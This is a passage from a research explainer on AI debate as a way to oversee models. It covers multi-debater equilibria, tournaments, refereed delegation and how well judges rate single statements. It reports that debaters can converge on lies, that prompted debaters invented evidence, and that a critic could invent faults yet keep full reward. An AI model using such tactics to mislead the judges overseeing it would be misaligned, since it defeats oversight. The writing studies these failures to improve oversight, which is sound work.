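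These advisers care about what the user does, whereas debaters in AI debate are rewarded for winning. Someone training debaters can choose the reward, and so can set two of them directly against each other. The argument for many sides is therefore most relevant to systems that keep some other aim despite their training. A second copy of the same model is useless against a bias that both copies share, but a model with the opposite bias could be valuable.

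### All the debaters in one debate

In the model that Sornwanee published in November 2026, putting all the debaters in the same debate and rewarding those who back the winning answer can make the outcome depend on whether the number of debaters is odd or even.

The debaters know the true answer, but the judge doesn't. They commit to answers in turn. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer. Otherwise, every debater gives one piece of evidence for its own answer in each round. Evidence for a false answer adds 1 to that answer's score, and evidence for the true answer adds 1 + λ. The judge begins with some opinion about each answer, adds up the evidence, and chooses the proposed answer with the highest total. The judge doesn't account for each debater selecting evidence that suits its case.

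A debater's payoff is

U = I + ε × (1 if the judge is right, 0 if not),

where I is 1 for the debater who receives the reward and 0 for the rest. The reward goes to one of the winners at random, so two winners average ½ each. A negative ε means that the debaters would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

When λ = 0.1 and ε = −0.1, the truth is slightly easier to support and the debaters are slightly malicious. With two possible answers and a long enough debate, the answer with more debaters wins. For instance, two liars add 2 points a round, while one honest debater adds only 1.1. If both answers have the same number of debaters, the truth wins because its evidence counts for a little more.

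With two debaters, the average payoffs are these:

| Alice's answer | Bob's answer | Judge's choice | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| true | false | true | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| false | true | true | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| false | false | false | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Bob does better by telling the truth whatever Alice has said. If she told the truth, he gets 0.4 for the truth and −0.1 for a lie. If she lied, he gets 0.9 for the truth and 0.5 for a lie. Alice knows this, so she expects 0.4 from the truth and −0.1 from a lie. Both tell the truth, although they would each do better if both lied.

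Now add a third debater, Carol, who answers last. There can be no tie, so the answer with two or three debaters wins.

| Alice's and Bob's answers | Carol's average if she tells the truth | Carol's average if she lies |
|---|---|---|
| both true | 0.23 | −0.1 |
| one true, one false | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| both false | 0 | 0.33 |

If Alice and Bob disagree, Carol decides who wins. She shares the reward with one other debater whichever side she takes, so her slight preference for the judge to be mistaken leads her to lie.

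Bob can predict how Carol will respond. If Alice has told the truth, Bob gets 0.23 by agreeing with her, because Carol will agree too, and 0.5 by lying, because Carol will join him. If Alice has lied, Bob gets 0 by contradicting her and 0.33 by agreeing. So Bob lies in both cases, and so does Carol. Alice would get 0 by telling the truth and 0.33 by lying, so she lies too. Since nobody disagrees, the judge never hears any evidence.

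Sornwanee proves that the same thing happens with larger groups. When λ is positive and ε is negative, an even number of debaters all tell the truth and an odd number all lie. The mirror theorem covers the case where both signs are reversed, so the truth is slightly harder to support and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right. In that case, an odd number all tell the truth and an even number all lie.

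This is because the judge's treatment of ties, which depends on λ, matters when the number is even, while the debaters' own preference, which depends on ε, matters when it is odd. The same backward reasoning covers the two combinations that the theorems leave out.

| | Truth slightly easier to support | Truth slightly harder to support |
|---|---|---|
| **Debaters slightly prefer a correct judge** | always truthful | truthful if odd, lie if even |
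| **Debaters slightly prefer a mistaken judge** | truthful if even, lie if odd | always lie |

A designer who knew both signs could use them to choose the number of debaters. But both might vary from question to question, and it would be hard to measure a slight preference that the debaters have reason to hide.

The theorems require λ to be smaller than 1/n and ε to be smaller than 1/n² in size, where n is the number of debaters. There must also be enough rounds to overcome the judge's initial opinion. If the judge starts 90% sure of the false answer and λ is 0.1, that takes 22 rounds. The debaters must also reason perfectly about what everyone after them will do, which becomes less plausible as the group grows.

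The order of speaking also matters. If Alice, Bob and Carol answered at the same time, agreeing on the truth and agreeing on the lie would both be equilibria, because anyone who gave a different answer from the other two would lose.

The least realistic assumption may be the way the judge adds up evidence. Three debaters count for more than two even if they repeat one another, and nobody can refute anything. If the judge instead gave each answer equal time, however many debaters backed it, the truth would win whenever anyone proposed it, as long as λ is above zero. If Alice and Bob have both lied, Carol gets 0.9 by telling the truth and 0.33 by joining them. Bob and Alice foresee this, so all three tell the truth, and the same reasoning works for any number of debaters. Sornwanee does not consider this rule. The rule would stop a large group from winning by its size, but it would not help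 when the truth is harder to support.

### Tournaments of two-player debates

Another way to give each answer equal time is to hold a tournament in which each debate compares two complete answers. Pair-per-step debate also uses pairs, but they take turns within one argument.

With 8 candidates, a knockout takes 7 debates, since each debate eliminates one candidate. If every candidate debates every other, there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 debates. With 100 candidates, a knockout takes 99 debates, and debating every pair takes 4,950.

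Suppose one candidate is honest and the judge picks it over any single opponent with probability 0.8. To win a knockout of 8, it has to win three debates in a row, which happens with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, so the judge picks the wrong winner almost half the time. With 1,024 candidates there are ten rounds, and the honest candidate's chance falls to 11%. Adding candidates makes it more likely that one of them proposes the right answer, but each extra round lowers the chance that this answer wins.

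Repeating each debate helps if the judge's errors are independent. The table compares three arrangements for 8 candidates. In the last row, we assume the seven others are evenly matched with one another.

| Arrangement | Number of debates | How often the honest candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 51% |
| Knockout, best of three | 14 to 21 | 72% |
| Everyone debates everyone | 28 | 54% alone in first place, 78% first or joint first |

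Best of three needs fewer debates than the full set of pairings and gives a clear winner more often. But a judge who finds one false answer especially convincing may make the same mistake all three times. The full set of pairings is less vulnerable to this because one bad result doesn't eliminate anyone.

The choice of tournament would matter less if the debate protocol made honest debaters win reliably. An honest debater who won each debate 99% of the time would win the knockout of 8 with probability 0.97. In theory, the two-player protocol of Li and colleagues can reach such a win rate through repetition, but only for arguments that small errors would not overturn.

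The order of speaking can also bias a tournament. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that the second speaker had an advantage when debaters took turns. Holding every debate in both orders would correct for this, but would require 56 debates instead of 28. The same study found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. This is encouraging for designs that assign one answer to each debater, since a model that can identify the correct answer may argue less well for a wrong one. However, in direct comparisons, arguments that went against a model's own beliefs tended to get higher quality ratings.

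### Cycles and how to combine the results

Cycles matter because they let the order of the debates decide who wins a knockout tournament. Suppose again that Alaska beats Bali, Bali beats Hawaii, and Hawaii beats Alaska. One destination has to wait while the other two debate, and the one that waits always wins. If Alaska debates Bali first, for example, Alaska wins and then loses to Hawaii.

Cycles can arise even if every judge is consistent. Suppose three judges rank the destinations as follows, with the best first:

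- Alaska, Bali, Hawaii
- Bali, Hawaii, Alaska
- Hawaii, Alaska, Bali

Two of three judges prefer Alaska to Bali, two prefer Bali to Hawaii, and two prefer Hawaii to Alaska. Voting theorists call this kind of cycle the Condorcet paradox. Holding all three debates at least reveals the cycle, because each destination wins once, but the cycle doesn't show in a knockout tournament, which holds only two of the debates.

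If a question has a true answer and the judge is reliable, the true answer beats every false one, and cycles among the false answers do no harm. For such a question, a cycle that includes the leading answers is a sign that the judge has made a mistake. A question of taste, such as where to go on holiday, may have no best answer. If Alice and Bob had to name their destinations at the same moment, the cycle would work like rock-paper-scissors, and in equilibrium both would choose each destination a third of the time.

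Even without a cycle, different ways of combining the debates can give different winners. Suppose eight candidate answers debate each other in pairs, and nine judges vote on each debate. The true answer is hard to explain, so it beats each of the other seven by only 5 votes to 4. One false answer loses to the true one but beats each of the remaining six by 9 votes to 0. The true answer wins the most debates, but this false answer gets the most votes in total, 58 to the true answer's 35.

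| | Debates won | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 7 | 35 |
| Popular false answer | 6 | 58 |

The right answer wins the most debates, but the false answer gets the most votes, mostly by beating weak opponents by wide margins. A designer who counts votes therefore also has to consider who else is in the tournament. But counting debates treats a 5–4 win the same as a 9–0 win, even though 5–4 is weak evidence if the judges' votes are noisy.

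Chess organisations use a third method, Elo ratings, which give each player a number and adjust it after every game. A player with a lead of d points has a winning chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of about 240 points gives an 80% chance. Ratings don't require every pair to meet, so they need fewer debates when there are many candidates. But they assume that strength is a single quantity, so the three destinations in the cycle would all end up with about the same rating.

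Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on Gemini models to propose research hypotheses, uses Elo ratings this way. It compares hypotheses two at a time, often through simulated scientific debates, and updates their ratings based on the results. Researchers can then focus on the highest-rated hypotheses. The results help rank the hypotheses but do not train the debaters to argue honestly. A highly rated hypothesis does well in such debates but may still fail in the laboratory.

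### When one honest candidate is enough

If an honest candidate could be sure of winning every debate, it would win the tournament however many dishonest ones took part. An honest candidate can be sure of winning when the debate is about the result of a computer program, because a referee can check a single step of a computation with certainty. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, call this approach refereed delegation. A client with a weak computer sends the same job to two or more servers and gets the correct result as long as one server is honest, even if the client doesn't know which one.

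A majority vote can't offer this, because seven dishonest servers that agree would outvote one honest server. In refereed delegation, the number of servers that give an answer doesn't affect whether it is accepted. *Verde* (2025) applies the method to machine learning, where a customer may want to check that a company has trained or run a model as promised.

1. The customer sends the job to several providers.
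2. If all of them return the same output, the customer accepts it.
3. If not, the referee treats providers with the same output as one.
4. Providers with different outputs commit to records of their intermediate results. The referee uses these to narrow the dispute to a small part of the program.
5. The referee checks that part and in the end accepts one of the outputs.

If all the providers are dishonest, the referee will expose all but one and accept the last one's wrong output. A tournament of debates has the same weakness, since one candidate must win even if all of them are wrong. To avoid this, the judge would need the option of rejecting the winner.

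The merging in step 3 has a less obvious danger in a tournament, which is that one debater can get a correct answer eliminated by defending it badly. Suppose the question is the number of primes up to 20, and Carol enters with the correct answer, 8. When Bob challenges her, she says that there are 3 up to 10 and 5 above 10. The true counts are 4 and 4, so Bob can prove her wrong. If the tournament then eliminates the answer 8 along with Carol, nobody else who gave that answer can win with it, and Carol might have made the error on purpose.

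*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) notes that a simple knockout fails because participants can lie while the referee is narrowing the dispute. In its design, each participant commits in advance to the whole history of the computation using a short digital fingerprint. The referee can then check every later statement against this fingerprint. In the primes example, Carol's faulty breakdown would have a different fingerprint from a correct one, so the two would enter the tournament as separate candidates, and her defeat would not affect an honest debater with the same total.

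With this change, an honest participant's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of dishonest ones. In a plain bracket, for example, the winner faces three disputes if there are eight candidates and ten if there are 1,024. However, each step of a dispute takes more work, and participants have to store a record with an entry for every step of the computation, which may be too large to store for long programs.

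Refereed delegation has been used in practice. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a prototype for Windows programs that ran efficiently on commercial cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one such protocol is used commercially in an application where the competing parties act strategically and the protocol gives them a reason to be truthful.

*Verde*'s guarantee doesn't carry over directly to debates about ordinary questions. It requires honest providers to produce outputs that are identical to the last bit, but two honest people would never write identical summaries of the same book. Debaters also can't easily commit in advance to every detail of an argument in ordinary language. Most importantly, the guarantee relies on a referee that never errs in checking a step, and a human judge may misjudge even a small claim. If such errors mean the honest side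 wins only 80% of its debates, one honest candidate among eight still has the same 51% chance of winning as in the simple knockout.

### Trials with groups of models

Recent trials have put three or more language models into a discussion and measured how well the group answers questions. The models are instructed to argue, agree or win, but they aren't trained on the results, so these trials can't show whether rewards for winning would make debaters more honest. They do show how much to expect from adding models alone, and how groups can go wrong before any training for debate.

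*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) tested groups of three, five and seven models on four sets of 100 questions. The models spoke in turn for up to five rounds, and the researchers compared several rules for stopping the discussion and choosing an answer. The baseline was one model answering alone.

On questions about legal contracts, single models did better than groups. One version of Qwen scored 72.8% alone and at most 71.0% as a group of three, and GPT-5-mini scored 83.4% alone and at most 80.6% as a group. On hard multiple-choice questions with ten options, groups tended to do better. Seven copies of Qwen scored 53.8% with the best rule, compared with 51.4% for one copy, a difference that was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Seven models speaking for five rounds produce 35 replies to a question, while a single model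 produces one. The comparison doesn't show how well independent answers and a vote would have done with the same amount of computation.

Bilgin and colleagues also tried a judge that scored each model's arguments on eight qualities, such as evidence and logical structure. This brought the largest gains for the smaller models. Three copies of a small Phi-4 model, for instance, reached 67.2% accuracy on general-knowledge questions. But the judge, GPT-5-mini, was much stronger than the models it judged, whereas AI debate is meant for judges that are weaker than the debaters.

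Discussion also did harm when models marked answers instead of producing them. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models a question, the correct answer and a student's solution, and asked whether the solution was right. In each debate, three models gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they never all agreed, the majority decided. Some groups combined different models, and others used one model at three levels of randomness. Debate lowered accuracy in every arrangement tested. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time, and a vote among three models without discussion added only 0.06 percentage points.

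One possible reason for such results is that models change how they talk more readily than what they conclude. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two and three models discuss 50 questions of political and social opinion. Between 70.7% and 96.3% of replies expressed strong agreement when the instructions were friendly, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% when they were hostile. Yet in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, a model's final choice was the same as its first. The questions had no right answers, so this stability was not necessarily a fault, but it does mean that prompted models can have a lively argument and still change very few of their answers.

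Telling models to compete can also make their arguments worse. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), a study of excessive competition in groups of models, used prompts that announced a single winner and threatened to remove the losers from the platform. Chen, Niu and colleagues used only two debaters, who helped a judge decide whether an answer contained a mistake, but compared competition directly with other instructions. When the debaters had to defend opposite verdicts, they invented evidence and made overconfident claims. For four of the six pairs of models, the result was 14 to 45 points worse than the better model working alone, on a 100-point scale that counts missed mistakes heavily.

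Asking the debaters to agree worked better, but on average it still did slightly worse than using the better model alone, because a strong model often gave up a correct judgement to agree with a weak model. The best instructions asked debaters to add missing evidence, quote the text exactly and admit when the other side was right. Chen, Niu and colleagues argue that competition alone does not ensure that debaters inform the judge, because a contest between two debaters always has an equilibrium in which neither says anything useful. Their proof concerns debaters with fixed opposite answers, but in the holiday debate Bob may choose any answer, including Alice's, so he never has to defend a bad one.

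## Judging single statements

In two-player debate, including each match of a tournament, the judge only has to say who won a finished debate. In pair-per-step debate, which has new debaters at every step, the judge has to say whether a statement in the middle was good or bad. Irving and colleagues gave this as the first difficulty with pair-per-step debate, and used Go as an example. An amateur can tell who won a game by counting the score, but can't tell which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the whole game.

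Some two-player rules let the judge ignore most of the transcript. Barnes and colleagues' rules narrow the last round to one claim, and the verdict on that round decides the debate. Li and colleagues also ask the judge about a single final claim. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements with a judge who can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge is good enough, much as an amateur can check that each move in Go is legal and then count the score. But this judge could not tell whether Alice₂ or Bob₂ did better if the answer depends on something Bob₉ said.

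### Scoring at once or at the end

The holiday debate shows how an early verdict can go wrong. The judge prefers Bali at first because it sounds warmer, switches to Alaska after the passport objection, and returns to Bali after Bob's reply. A judge who scores each statement as soon as it is made rewards whatever looks best before anyone has answered it. Irving and colleagues therefore don't end the debate when the judge first feels sure.

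Waiting to judge a statement until later debaters have spoken has the drawback of rewarding the speaker for influencing them, as the loan experiment in *MONA* showed. It also gives the judge more to remember.

One could measure how much the choice between early and late scoring matters. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, to check that the debate is settling. If each new statement still reverses the judge's opinion at the end, the debate isn't working. With many pairs, the judge could similarly give a provisional verdict on each pair immediately and a final one at the end. Early scoring loses little if the two verdicts differ in 5% of cases, but it often rewards the wrong debater if they differ in 40% and the final verdicts are more accurate.

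### Comparing, grading and leaving out

The simplest way to judge is to compare the two statements in a pair. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that people are often better at comparing two things than at grading one. But a comparison has to produce a winner even if both statements are bad. For example, there are 4 primes between 10 and 20. If Alice₁ says 6 and Bob₁ says 5, Bob₁ gets +1, the same score as for a true statement.

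On a scale from 0 to 10, the judge might give Alice₁'s statement a 1 and Bob₁'s a 2. Each debater's reward can then be their own grade minus their opponent's, divided by 10, so that Bob₁ gets 0.1 and Alice₁ gets −0.1. This keeps the pair zero-sum. A debater whose true statement is graded 9 against a false one graded 1 would get 0.8.

Irving and colleagues were unsure how to ask people for graded scores, but they noted that inconsistent win-or-lose verdicts can produce graded rewards on average. If the judge picks Bob₁ 55% of the time, Bob₁'s average reward is 0.1 without anyone assigning a score.

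The judge could also ask how the debate would have gone without a statement. Go programs find mistakes in a similar way, by comparing a player's estimated chance of winning before and after a move. One untested way to do this in debate is to have new debaters continue many times from the point where Bob₂ remarks that 15 is 3 times 5, both with and without the remark, and count how often the judge ends up believing there are 8 primes. If this happens in 70% of continuations with the remark and 60% without it, the remark raised the chance of that outcome by about 10 percentage points.

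This method would take 400 debates to judge one statement with 200 continuations of each kind, and the estimate would still have a standard error of about 5 points. It also fails when two debaters make the same point, because removing either remark changes nothing and neither debater gets credit. And it works only if someone already knows that the answer is 8. Otherwise it measures how far a statement moved the judge, and a convincing lie can score well.

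### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. The judge then doesn't have to weigh the overall strength of two arguments. A debater caught lying loses, and the judge can accept anything both debaters agree on.

The assumption may be false, but Barnes and colleagues argued that this doesn't matter if the debaters play perfectly. If honesty wins more than half the time against every dishonest strategy, each debater does best by being honest, whatever the judge does when both lie. Training could still go wrong if both debaters begin as liars, because the judge may not reliably reward the one who lies less, and then neither could improve gradually. A commenter replied that the more blatant liar would usually get caught first. That would help, but how much depends on how severely judges punish lies about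 side issues.

There is slight evidence that looking for contradictions is a good way to judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates in which one debater exploited a cognitive bias. Of the 8 judges who decided by looking at inconsistencies, 2 sided with that debater, compared with 119 of the 188 others (63%). Eight judges are too few to prove much, and they may have been more careful than the others anyway.

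With many pairs, a judge can infer much less from the assumption that at least one debater is honest. In a two-player debate, a judge who catches Alice claiming that 15 is prime can conclude that Bob is honest and believe everything he said. With five pairs, the natural version of the assumption is that each pair contains at least one honest debater. A judge who catches Alice₂ in a lie then knows that Bob₂ is honest, but learns nothing about Bob₃. If exactly one debater in each pair is honest, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, compared with 2 in a two-player debate. In the earlier replay of the primes debate, Bob₀ gave the right total and Bob₁ abandoned it, so a judge who trusted every Bob would have made a mistake at the next step.

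Agreement is also less useful. If Alice₁ and Bob₁ agree that a claim is true and Alice₃ and Bob₃ agree that it is false, the assumption must be wrong for one of the pairs, and the judge doesn't know which.

The argument about perfect play still works, but only if honesty wins more than half the time at every step, whatever the other pairs have said. This condition is stronger than the one for two-player debate, where the judge can be very bad at judging step 2 as long as the rest of the debate exposes the lie.

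### How accurate the judge has to be

Suppose a judge picks the honest debater over a dishonest one 80% of the time, and errors in different pairs are independent. The chance of getting all five pairs right is 0.8⁵, or 33%. To get all five right 90% of the time, the judge would need to be about 98% accurate on each pair. For comparison, Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges who, after at most ten minutes, were right about a whole debate more than 90% of the time.

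Training does not need nearly as accurate a judge. If the winner of each pair scores +1 and the loser −1, an honest debater averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against a dishonest one, where p is the judge's accuracy. At 80% accuracy, this average is 0.6. Two honest debaters average 0 each, as do two equally convincing dishonest ones. A debater therefore gains 0.6 on average by switching from lying to honesty, whether its opponent is honest or dishonest.

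The last column of the table gives roughly how many pairs are needed for this average to be two standard errors from zero, and so distinguishable from chance.

| Judge's accuracy on each pair | All five verdicts right | Average reward for honesty | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.6 | 7 |
| 60% | 8% | 0.2 | 96 |
| 55% | 5% | 0.1 | 400 |
| 51% | 3% | 0.02 | 10,000 |
| 45% | 2% | −0.1 | 400 |

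In the last row, training punishes honesty, and more training makes the debaters better liars.

A high average accuracy can hide such a step. If the judge is 95% accurate at four steps and 30% accurate at the fifth, the average is 82%. But the fifth pair gets its reward only from the fifth verdict, so an honest debater there averages −0.4 and learns to lie. The judge's errors may depend on the kind of statement rather than its position in the debate. For example, a judge might be reliable on arithmetic but unreliable on claims about cause and effect, so anyone testing a judge should measure accuracy separately for each kind of statement.

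The 33% chance that all five verdicts are right depends on the judge's errors being independent, but the average reward doesn't. If the judge gets every pair right on topics it understands and every pair wrong on topics it misunderstands, all five verdicts are right 80% of the time, and the average reward for honesty is still 0.6.

Using more judges helps if each one is usually right and they make different mistakes. A majority of three independent judges who are each 80% accurate is right 89.6% of the time. If each is 45% accurate, the majority is right only 42.5% of the time, so voting makes a bad step worse. Laddha and colleagues give a formula for judges who share mistakes. If each of K judges errs with probability ε, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

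ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

For ε = 0.2, the variance of the judges' average verdict is 0.16 with one judge and 0.053 with three independent judges. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.8, using three judges reduces the variance only to 0.139. In tests, the best judges shared most of their mistakes, so voting barely helped.

### Finding the first mistake

The best evidence on judging single steps comes from mathematics, because experts can say which steps are wrong. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that three leading models had written to recent olympiad problems. Experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 58% of them correct. The researchers then tested 29 AI judges using balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct items and on incorrect ones.

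| Judge | Is the whole solution right? | Is each step right? | Which step is the first mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 83.4% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | 56.2% | 52.4% |

The results for the two stronger judges are an example of the Go problem. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since a judge who objects to the wrong step still gets credit for rejecting the solution. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) counts wrong solutions that the judge accepted separately from those it rejected while blaming the wrong step. Blaming the wrong step may be harmless for training two whole-debate players, but in pair-per-step debate an innocent debater loses a point.

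The middle column is the closest to what a pair needs and is easy to convert into a reward. Suppose the judge marks each statement right (1) or wrong (0), and a debater's reward is its own mark minus its opponent's. If the judge passes true statements with probability a and rejects false ones with probability b, an honest debater facing a liar earns an average reward of a − (1 − b) = a + b − 1. Balanced accuracy B is (a + b)/2, so the average reward is 2B − 1, the same formula as before. It would be 0.73 with GPT-5's marks and only 0.12 with GPT-4.1's.

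Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges passed nearly every step, which makes a close to 1 and b close to 0. The reward is then close to zero for everyone, so the debaters learn nothing about honesty from it. A judge who rejects everything has the same effect as a lenient one.

Asking a judge to go step by step can make it reject correct proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on whole olympiad proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's by 27.3%, because the model began rejecting correct proofs. Naik and colleagues think it may have missed the overall structure, which can resolve something that looks wrong in isolation. In *Hard2Verify*, however, marking every step raised GPT-5's score for finding the first mistake from 70.6% to 76.7%.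 A designer should probably try both kinds of prompt and check how many correct statements each one rejects.

In *Hard2Verify*, letting the open model gpt-oss-120B reason for longer raised its score on single steps from 61 to 75, on a scale that penalises judges that are good only at passing steps or only at rejecting them. Taking the majority of up to 16 quick judgments from a smaller model made almost no difference. But Naik and colleagues got a gain by varying the prompt. A set of 12 prompts found 137 of the 140 errors, while the strictest single prompt found 108. One of their prompts told the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was not trivial. This dealt with a common failure, in which a judge silently fills a gap and then approves the result.

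Newer models are much better at the easier question of whether a proof is correct. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 answered it with 98% accuracy, but performance dropped when models also had to show where and how a wrong proof failed. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), most models struggled to find the first mistake in a student's solution even when they were given the right one. When one model tried to correct the student's work, it often left the mistake in and added false steps later to reach the known answer, although it could solve the problem by itself. Unfamiliar material is harder still. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a trial on 21 research-level proofs, reports that the checker accepted flawed proofs because they presented unfamiliar false mathematics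 in a rigorous-looking form.

These tests also differ in how they mark a step that reasons correctly from an earlier mistake, which matters for pairs. Pandit and colleagues count the step as wrong, while *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) instructs its AI judge to count it as right. Counting it as wrong seems less fair to Alice₇, who did not make Alice₂'s mistake, but better for training, provided that Alice₇ could have found the mistake. It gives Alice₇ a reason to check what Alice₂ said before building on it, and pair-per-step debate otherwise gives later debaters little reason to check earlier steps.

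Debaters can do some of the searching for false statements. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. By calling it the first, she accepts everything before it, so she can't switch to an earlier line when Bob defends the lemma. Two debaters could likewise each be required to name the earliest false statement in the debate so far. The judge would then have to check only one or two statements instead of all of them.

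### Criticising the criticism

Checking an objection may be easier than finding one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to train a model that writes proofs. Li and colleagues describe the training as debate-like because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

The first critic lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was originally 1 minus the distance between its score and an expert's, so if a proof deserved 0, the critic could give it 0, invent a fault and still get the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore used experts' marks to train a second critic to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the first critic's reward by the second critic's mark, so an invented fault could reduce that reward to zero.

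With this change, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The second critic supplied both the training reward and these quality marks, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the criticisms to its marking rather than making them better. But the arrangement worked well enough to replace human labelling in the last two rounds of training. For each new proof, the system collected many criticisms and checked each reported fault by majority vote. If the vote upheld enough of the harshest criticisms, the proof got their score. If it upheld no criticisms, the proof got 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert opinion.

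A judge of pairs could use the same multiplication. Bob₀ may be right that 9 is too high but give a false reason, such as that 13 is not prime. If the judge looks only at his conclusion, Bob₀ learns that his reasons don't need to be true.

Wen and colleagues tested whether each further level of criticism is easier for people. Their 32 participants answered multiple-choice questions at four levels. At the first level they answered alone, and at the second they read two other people's answers before choosing. At the third they also read two of the resulting criticisms, and at the fourth they added two criticisms of those criticisms to their reading. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8%, while the time per judgment stayed at about 15 minutes.

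Most of that rise comes from having more people's work to draw on. The last level takes about as much effort as seven separate answers, and a majority vote among seven answers was right 85.9% of the time. A vote among three people at the level below was right 91.2% of the time, and the last level beat it by less than two questions out of 64. The last level did better on an English test, scoring 67.2% against at most 63.3% for the votes.

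The AI models Wen and colleagues tested mostly did not improve with further levels of criticism. When the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 saw one right answer and one wrong one, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time, and after two more levels of criticism it did so 52.3% of the time. A judge faced with two disagreeing debaters is in much the same position, and if these figures were treated as pair verdicts, honesty would average only 0.11 and 0.05. The models were small, dated from 2024 and had not been trained as critics, so Shao and colleagues' results are a better guide to what training can achieve, at least in mathematics.

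### Weak judges and their beliefs

The other 2026 studies asked weak judges about whole debates or answers. Judging a statement in the middle of a debate is probably harder, so their results are more likely to overstate than understate how well a judge of pairs would do.

A judge can fail by trusting a critic too readily. Elasky and colleagues read samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out independently. In the three model pairings where a critic helped, judges with a critic had done so in 91% to 100% of the sampled verdicts. In one of the two pairings where a critic didn't help, the judge had done so in 67% to 82% of them without a critic and 16% to 31% with one.

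Further replies may help some judges. In the three successful pairings, the verdict was the same with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time, so one criticism was enough. Kenton and colleagues, who trained their debaters, weakened the judge until it could not solve the problems alone. Letting Alice answer Bob's criticism then brought accuracy almost back to the level the standard judge reached without her answer. For pairs, this suggests a weak judge may need several steps on the same point before giving a verdict.

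Very weak judges may do better if the two sides cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the cooperative procedure, while two groups of stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The study used only one pair of models and did not reward them for winning. If the models were trained, cooperation would bring back the risk that both sides agree on a lie.

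The largest of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), included 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts by AI models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half the judges started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one, such as the belief that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

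People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Hearing only one side did not help. At 57.6% accuracy, honesty would earn a small but positive average reward of 0.15. Group votes were 62.5% accurate, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more.

The researchers wrote the true or false belief into the AI judges' instructions. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debate moved the judges further towards whichever belief they were given.

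| Belief in the judge's instructions | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Reward for honesty after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91.2% | 97.1% | 0.94 |
| False | 10.9% | 3.9% | −0.92 |

The last column applies the formula 2p − 1. Averaged over both kinds of judge, the reward for honesty is close to zero. But in training, a judge may hold the same false belief in every debate on a topic, and debaters would then learn to lie about it. Not every model behaved this way. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's p rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, which is still low enough to penalize honesty.

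When not told what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Larger panels did no better than small ones. Discussion among seven judges based on different models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while discussion among seven copies of one model didn't help. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

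Human judges were more accurate when they were more confident. Across all the debates they judged, 61.3% of verdicts were right, compared with 75% of verdicts given with at least 85% confidence. If training used only those confident verdicts, the honest debater's average score per scored debate would rise from 0.23 to 0.5, but more than 70% of debates would go unscored. With many pairs, the judge could also leave individual pairs unscored when its confidence was low, but a debater who was losing an exchange would then have a reason to make it confusing.

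## Training and testing more than two debaters

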